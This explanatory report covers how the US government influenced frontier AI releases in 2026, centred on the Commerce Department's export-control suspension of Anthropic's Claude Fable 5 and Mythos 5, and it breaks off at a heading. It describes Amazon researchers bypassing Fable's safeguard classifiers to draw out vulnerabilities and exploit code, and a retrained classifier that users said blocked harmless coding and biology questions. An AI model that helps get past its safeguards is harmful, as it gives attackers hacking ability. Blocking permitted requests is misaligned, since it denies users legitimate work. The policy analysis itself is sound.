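# Government leverage over the release and deployment of frontier AI models

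## Who decides when an AI model is released, changed or withdrawn?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of private companies train them, run most of them on servers they own or rent, and decide when others may use them. Governments have begun to intervene in those decisions through statutes, contracts, export controls and requests, most visibly in the United States in 2026. Governments also buy the models, so they rely on vendors that set the release dates, safeguards and terms. A government's actual control over these decisions depends on what the companies would do if it didn't intervene.

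### What counts as a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the best ones available at the time. Which models qualify therefore changes with every major launch, as the Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This is awkward for lawmakers, who need a fixed threshold. Some statutes base theirs on the computing power used in training. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, instead uses a classified measure of a model's hacking ability. Third Way, a Washington think tank, considers finding the correct definition less pressing than whether a policy covers the most worrying capabilities. But a developer still has to know whether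 a rule covers its model before it can plan a launch.

The Center for American Progress, also a Washington think tank, puts three US companies clearly in the lead and names several others that are building frontier models:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; a non-profit foundation controls it.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models, including the Mythos and Fable lines, and went public in November 2026.
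- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini.
- Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are US technology companies with frontier projects of their own.
- DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese developers, best known for models that anyone can download.

### Who holds the weights

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Weights can be very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. Developers guard the file because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists encryption, detailed logging and approval by several people among the protections for unreleased weights.

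Most people use frontier models in hosted form. The weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partner, and customers send requests over a network. The host can therefore change the model's behaviour for everyone overnight, cut off one customer, or switch the model off.

A vendor can also install a copy of the model on a customer's own systems, such as a government network with no internet connection, and the customer then runs it. On such a network, the vendor cannot remotely disable the copy or add a new filter, and it may not be able to see what people ask the model to do. The vendor keeps whatever control its contract provides, and it decides whether to supply the next version.

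A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up both kinds of control. Microsoft (2026), in an industry letter supporting such models, says anyone can download, inspect, modify and run them on their own infrastructure. Nobody can recall the copies, and misuse is harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. An order could still reach the companies that host open-weight models for others, which OpenAI calls inference providers in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It could also reach the deployers that build the models into products for end users, but not a copy on a private machine abroad.

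A public authority can keep an open-weight model out of circulation only before its weights are published. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, has listed government review and approval before publication as one regulatory option. Without such a rule, the developer decides, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no common standard among developers for when or how to publish the weights of an advanced model. A developer can also choose differently from one model to the next. Meta was the company most identified with open weights after it released Llama 2 in 2023, but it released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026 without publishing the weights, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

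### From training to retirement

During training, the developer alone decides how large a model to build, what data to use, and when to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to write rules for themselves, which they also apply themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use, as a goal. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, even when its own policy does not require it.

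Next, the company's own staff start using the model, often to speed up AI research itself. This stage gets far less public attention than a launch. In 2025 *AI Behind Closed Doors* concluded that governance of such internal deployment appeared to be absent. A year later Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, still found limited outside oversight, although California, New York and the European Union had begun to ask for private periodic reports. OpenAI has since added its own check, requiring that a model called Astra be evaluated for alignment, roughly whether it behaves as its makers intend, before wider use inside the company. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start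 only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, and its staff may be using the model in the meantime.

Trusted-partner access comes next. The developer selects the organisations that may use the model. ORF Middle East reported that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in this way in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit software flaws. In 2024, Anthropic had said it would judge applicants by their trustworthiness and by how beneficial their intended use was. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main internal safety policy, describes a similar approach, with identity checks and a gradual widening of access.

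General release has the most elaborate procedure of any step, and at both OpenAI and Anthropic a very small number of people make the final decision. Under the 2025 text of OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, but Stokel-Walker, in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), still described this division of roles in November.

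At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision under a policy that Anthropic (2026) calls voluntary. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when a major part of the case for going ahead is that rivals' models pose the risk anyway. Anthropic says the trust's members hold no shares and are independent of management and investors. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and that its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

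It is unclear whether anyone inside Anthropic could overrule the executives in practice. The trust appoints four of the company's seven directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which gives them control of the other three seats. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing as saying that it decides case by case and may delay a model, restrict access to it or not release it generally, and that a board committee helps oversee safety. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for such questions to go to the board.

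OpenAI has a clearer internal check on releases, which a public official helped to create. When the company restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. The memorandum gives a safety committee of the controlling foundation authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, though the committee's chair does not. The state thus secured a stronger veto over releases, but the committee decides whether to use it.

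After release, the host can keep changing the product without the customer's consent. It can retrain the filters that screen requests and answers, block accounts, or rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request. Anthropic described several of these tools in 2024 as ways to respond to newly discovered jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. For models subject to EU law, OpenAI commits to revising its published risk report if further training materially changes what a model can do, and otherwise to considering every six months whether to revise it. Smaller changes can be made without a revision. Sharma advises corporate buyers to negotiate for notice when promised protections materially change, as well as for remedies and the right to leave the contract, which suggests that such terms are not standard.

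The vendor also decides when to replace and retire a model. When a new model becomes the default, customers can often stay on a pinned version, a fixed copy that behaves the same over time, until the vendor retires it. A customer with its own copy of the weights can keep using the model for longer, subject to its licence, and a user of an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely without the developer's support.

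Outsiders have little formal say in these decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and finds no structure that connects them. At most laboratories, according to the paper, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Such a requirement would come from the state.

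### Four ways a state can act

These are the public bodies that matter most:

- The White House issues executive orders and deals directly with the companies.
- The US Commerce Department administers export controls and houses CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models.
- The US Defense Department, or Pentagon, buys models for military and classified work.
- The US Congress could create a statutory power over releases.
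- California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier developers.
- The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
- The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for the British government.

As a regulator, a state acts through published law. It can demand documents, set conditions, and issue orders that a company may contest in court. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and an Irish subsidiary is responsible for its compliance in Europe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that EU rules require developers to explain in their model reports why they went ahead with a deployment. The company still makes the decision, but its explanation creates a record that an authority can later use against it.

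As a customer, a state can negotiate with the vendor for a fixed model version, notice of changes, or permission for uses that the vendor's usage policy prohibits. The vendor can refuse, and a contract formally binds only the parties to it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's safety policy, so a state's requests can conflict with the vendor's own rules before a contract is signed. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that reached the federal courts in 2026 arose from terms of use.

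A state acting as a security authority can use information and legal tools that ordinary regulators lack. Reddy observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer can learn whether its model is "covered" under Executive Order 14409 only by talking to the government, because the test is classified. Export law also gives the state direct power over developers. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even when that person is in California. An export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two released models in June 2026.

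A government can influence a model's release informally, without using a legal instrument. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, saying the US government had requested this. The Center for American Progress argues that the request carried weight because the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but it remains an inference about OpenAI's motive. OpenAI referred to ongoing engagement with the government, and a company may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company cooperated willingly or gave in to pressure, and there may be no written order for a court to review.

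The roles overlap. A government can have a contract with a developer, control its exports and ask it for a favour at the same time, and the developer will consider the whole relationship when responding to any one of these.

### Delay, block, recall, compel

Leverage, in what follows, means a public body's ability to change what a developer does about release, updates or terms of use, whether by law, purchasing or pressure. A meeting that changes nothing is not leverage, and neither is a request to do what the company had already planned. This makes leverage hard to measure from outside, since the company's original plan is usually private. (GPT-5.6 is an exception: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had been planning an open launch.)

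A state can hold four separate powers over an AI model, including the power to delay its release and the power to block it. Sharma suggests that boards model a 90-day delay before approving a launch and ask which computing bills would continue and what the company would still owe its customers. The same calculation gives a rough estimate of what a delay requested by a government would cost the developer. A block has no end date, but a long delay can have nearly the same effect because models become outdated within months. A block also applies only in the country that imposes it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments can regulate only at home, while the AI race is global.

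Recall means making a developer withdraw a model that people already use. It works best when the model is hosted, needs the customer's cooperation when the customer has a copy, and fails when the weights are open. Compelling supply means making a developer provide a model to the state when the developer would rather not, or not on the state's terms. Having the weights would meet only part of the state's demand, because without the developer's help it could run the current model, but that model would fall behind newer ones.

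The table sets out what each power would mean at each stage, whether or not any authority has it.

| Stage | Delay | Block | Recall | Compel supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Hold a run until safety documents are ready | Forbid the run | Order deletion of the weights | Order a model built for the state |
| Use inside the company | Require tests before staff use | Forbid internal use | Halt use already under way | Give state testers access |
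| Trusted-partner access | Postpone the first partners | Exclude a partner | Cut off a partner | Add a public body to the list |
| General release | Prolong the partner stage | Forbid release | Take the model offline | Require sale to the state |
| Changes to safeguards | Hold a change until after tests | Forbid looser safeguards | Restore the earlier ones | Require a version with fewer limits |
| Replacement | Postpone the switch | Keep the old default | Return to the old version | Deliver the successor |
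| Retirement | Extend the deadline | Forbid the shutdown | Does not apply | Keep the model running for public users |

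## Can a government take a released model off the market?

The United States government took a released model off the market in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone for almost three weeks. No court ruled on the order, and several export-control specialists doubt that it was lawful. The order was still effective because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, and because Anthropic complied before negotiating.

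### Launch and shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with hacking or answers that seem to provide it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's staff, private testers and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company claimed that the US government had approved the launch.

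Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around the safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The Politico article *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a government request for feedback. By Friday morning, June 12, the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and the president's chief of staff were discussing the matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then took part in three calls with officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and left the rest of the safeguards intact. The officials, who had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings, did not accept his argument and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily.

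Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and left its older ones running.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the order. On June 18 four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal authority and his evidence. Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

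### How a ban on foreign users became a ban on everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items and exporters check their products against it. BIS can also send one company a private is-informed letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a named item or activity. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. BIS has sent such letters to chip companies, including Nvidia, about sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that they often came before broader public restrictions.

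*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) lists the four kinds of transfer for which Lutnick's letter required a licence. Three are sending the models out of the United States, from one foreign country to another, or onward within a foreign country. The fourth is the deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as a shipment to that person's home country. The rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents, but it covers an engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

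Anthropic shut down access for everyone, which the letter did not require, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that customers open an account with an email address and a form that does not ask for citizenship, and that a cheap privacy tool can disguise their location. Many people also use a model without logging in to it, through a coding tool or sales platform that their employer has connected to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warns that these indirect uses could count as deemed exports too. With 90 minutes to act and criminal penalties for a mistake, Anthropic had little reason to try anything narrower. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a total shutdown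 may also have served the company politically by making the order's burden visible to American customers.

A later order might cut off foreigners without taking the model away from Americans. HSF Kramer reports that during the dispute Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which could let it tell the two groups apart. Sparing Americans would make it politically easier at home for the government to use the power again.

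### Which power the Commerce Department invoked

The government did not publish the letter, so the first commentators had to guess at its basis. Just Security correctly identified the 2018 act but pointed to the authority behind the earlier chip letters, which covers activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Reuters saw the letter on June 15 and Bloomberg published it the next day. Lutnick had relied on two other provisions:

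- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries.

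The second provision fits the order badly because it concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that worry.

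The first provision has a procedural problem. The statute requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging. In the letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. There were only three days between the launch and the letter, which left very little time for public notice.

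### What the bypass showed

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. They disagree about how much this matters.

The government saw the classifiers as the only barrier between a public product and a model that Anthropic itself would give only to selected partners. If they could fail, a foreign intelligence service might gain the model's hacking ability. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He said officials had asked the company to fix the flaw or pull the model, and it refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White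 House official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. It said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic also said it had set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a margin for error, and that the bypass had let through only requests within that margin. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be far more serious, but nobody had found one by June 30.

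The comparison is the most detailed public evidence on either side, and outside researchers could repeat it, but it comes from Anthropic, which wanted its model back on the market. It shows that Fable's answers in the Amazon report were not special, but it can't show that a determined attacker would have stopped there. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If so, Commerce recalled the model over safeguards that its own specialists later rated highly.

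The department's choice of target also raised suspicion. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over terms of use, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the new order. However, Sacks said the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and thought the problem should be easy to resolve, and the department lifted the controls within 18 days. Officials may have been truly alarmed and also more willing to act against Anthropic than against another company, but the public record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

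### What Anthropic changed and promised

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. Lutnick's June 26 letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes at length, removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed off the market. This order makes sense for an export regulator, who can vet named users but not the general public.

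To get Fable back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained within days that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions.

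Anthropic also made promises. Lutnick's withdrawal letter lists three, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic offered designated agencies expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, with its engineers working alongside the testers. It also promised quick notice of serious jailbreaks, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard.

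Anthropic said less about how a government should decide when a jailbreak justifies action, but it did begin drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. No such scale existed on June 12, so officials and the company had no common way to describe how severe the finding was.

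The new classifier is the clearest case of leverage in the episode. Anthropic regarded the blocked behaviour as routine defensive work, so without the order it probably would not have made its product worse at coding to prevent that behaviour. The promises are harder to attribute to the order because the company had already worked with federal testers for nearly two years and had given the government access to Fable before launch.

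Lutnick described the outcome as a regulator would. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," although Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing of models. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, observes that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

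### Is using a hosted model an export?

Whether a government can take a released model off the market depends on what it says has crossed the border. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The law applies most clearly to model weights, because they are the technology itself and giving them to a foreign national is probably a release in the legal sense. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have left the public service running. It would also have denied access to Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

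A more inventive argument would be that the regulations cover the model's answers. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and detailed help with building an attack tool might qualify. The user also clearly receives the answer. Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter. He named the two models but, as Mayer Brown notes, did not identify any controlled item that they were needed to develop, produce or use.

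That leaves access, which the letter did restrict and where the department's own record is against it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it reveals nothing. Someone who types a question into Fable and reads the reply sees neither its weights nor its code. Congress also seems to have thought the power was missing: in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. (The inference isn't airtight, as legislatures sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims.)

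The government has a serious reply. The export lawyer Loveless (2026) argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that when officials fear foreigners are gaining a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the transfer and argue about the details later. The department could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a rival can reproduce much of a model's ability this way, access to the model does transfer some of the technology.

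Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the chance of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chat with a model one. This is a strong answer on deemed exports inside the United States, and the 2009–2014 opinions address much of what it leaves open abroad.

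Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on June 15, before the text was public. Lawyers who had read the text were more doubtful. They thought the department could probably control who handles the weights, but that its claim over ordinary use of a hosted model was weak.

Better legal routes may exist. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models cause concern. BIS issued a general rule on remote access in November 2026, but it covers chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule regulates what the owner of a physical item does with it, so it doesn't settle whether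 sending a prompt to a model and receiving a reply counts as an export of the model.

### What review can a company get?

A company that receives an is-informed letter can apply for a licence. In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply through the department's ordinary online portal and to mention the letter. Officials in the department that had just imposed the restriction would then decide the application. The four House members asked what criteria the officials would use and how long they would take.

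A company can also sue, but Section 4821 of the 2018 act makes this harder. It exempts most decisions under the act from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. The company can still argue that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but it cannot count on the ordinary claim that an agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence, which would be important in a dispute about what a jailbreak proved.

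Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with staff in Canada, filed suit in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows and cut off a model integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records, and the court never ruled on whether the order exceeded the Act.

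HSF Kramer concludes from this that cooperation can be faster and more effective than litigation. It probably was for Anthropic, since even a quick lawsuit might have taken longer than the 18 days. But if every recipient cooperates for the same reason, the department can keep using a doubtful power. The developer has the best grounds to sue but also the most to lose by antagonising the government, and a customer no longer has a reason to sue once the service comes back.

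### Does publishing code count as speech?

In the 1990s the US government controlled the export of encryption software and required a licence to publish it abroad or online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. A district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit court of appeals agreed that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigned against the encryption rules, argues that controls on Fable and Mythos raise the same concerns.

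The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* makes the boldest version of the argument: code is speech, AI models are code, so the government may not control AI models. The first step is less secure than it looks, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's case in order to rehear it, the government then relaxed its rules, and the full court never issued a replacement. The second step is weaker still, because Bernstein had written a text that other specialists could read and discuss, while a model's weights are billions of numbers, produced by training, that nobody composed and nobody can read in that way. In any case, Anthropic was selling the use of Fable, not trying to publish its code or weights.

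Other free-speech arguments suit a hosted model better. One is that users lose a source of information and a tool for writing. Legion made a related claim, that Fable and its answers are "informational materials," which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. The Export Control Reform Act has no such exemption, so the claim helps only if the government relies on the emergency statute. Another argument concerns the new classifier. The speechmap blog post *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* objects that officials reviewed in private what a widely used model would refuse to discuss, with no published standard and no means of review. This objection is closer to courts' traditional concerns because the restriction falls on particular content. Anthropic would answer that it built the classifier itself, and a court would have to decide how free that choice was with the export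 controls still in force.

EFF also suspects that the controls may have been meant to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. A retaliation claim would depend on whether officials acted because of what the company had said, not on whether a model is speech. It would need evidence of that motive, and the government could point to the security concern as another explanation.

The 1990s cases would matter most if the government tried to stop a developer from publishing weights. Bernstein also wanted to publish, and a licence requirement would again force the publisher to get permission first. But no precedent settles the question, and courts might distinguish a file of weights from a readable program or accept the restriction because the danger is grave enough.

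### Why the same order fails on open weights

An export licence requirement applies to future transfers. Under the Commerce Department's theory, every session with a hosted model is a new transfer, so a ban on transfers also stops people from using the model. Anthropic could enforce such a ban in an evening by refusing requests, and the cloud companies that resell its models could do the same. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, they can run it without another transfer, so a licence requirement can't stop them from using it.

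The department's rules already reflected this difference. The Biden administration created a licence category for the weights of advanced models, but it did not cover open-weight models because, as Reddie explains, nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. The Trump administration declined to enforce the category. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests, comes from Moonshot AI, whose best-known models have open weights. If those tests are sound, an attacker who lost access to Fable on June 12 could have done the same work with Kimi that night. The House members asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained in unrestricted use.

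The recall withheld any capabilities that Fable had and downloadable models lacked. By Anthropic's account there were none in this case, but there might be many with a stronger model or a wider jailbreak. The recall's benefit lasts only until an open-weight model catches up. To stop an American developer from publishing weights, the government would have to send its letter before the upload, when the free-speech objection is strongest. This approach would not work on a Chinese developer, because the government would have nobody to send the letter to.

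## How voluntary is government review before release?

Formally, a US developer can skip government review. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 invites companies to show their strongest models to security agencies before other outsiders get them, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI gave up the open launch it had planned for GPT-5.6 later that month because the government asked it to. No developer is publicly known to have refused such a request before a launch, so outsiders can only guess at the consequences of refusing.

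### What the order says

Section 3 of the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers pre-release review. It gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic-surveillance agency, decides which models meet it.

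The departments also had to design a voluntary framework together with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before selected organisations get the model, rather than immediately before the public launch, and the order does not limit how long only those organisations may have it. A developer could follow the text exactly and still spend months between the first government test and general release. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days, and such advice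 can make an optional step part of launch schedules.

Only hacking ability counts toward the threshold. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful for making a biological weapon would fall outside the order. The order doesn't say what happens if a model does badly in the tests, or whether a retrained version of a reviewed model needs a new review. It sets no pass mark, gives the agencies no power to extend the 30 days, and requires them to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate." Another law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, notes that the order doesn't define "trusted partners" either.

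The disclaimer in section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. It applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves whatever powers departments have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later to force Fable 5 off the market. The Center for American Progress calls this a stark contradiction of the order. It certainly went against the order's declared spirit, but the wording did not rule it out. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue on the basis of the order.

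### Earlier tests and a longer draft

Federal testing before release predates the order. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the Commerce Department's testing center, now called CAISI, examine their models before deployment since 2024, and many other leading laboratories joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The institute argues that the government can achieve its aims through such agreements, without coercive authority and without holding up models to extract political concessions.

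The order built on this practice but put a different agency, the NSA, in charge. Section 3 gives Commerce only a consulting role, through its standards institute. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes the choice of an intelligence agency to lead the evaluation of commercial AI as significant. The NSA knows far more about hacking than a standards office does, but it keeps most of its work secret, so the companies' competitors and the public have less chance of learning how it reached a judgement.

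The version Trump signed was milder than the one he had been due to sign in May. He called off that ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026) reports that the May draft gave the government a 90-day window and, citing the Council on Foreign Relations, that this was dropped over concerns about competition with China. If both accounts are right, companies had changed the government's plan for reviews before it affected any of their own plans. The shorter window matters commercially because a leading model may keep its lead for only a few months.

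### The GPT-5.6 request

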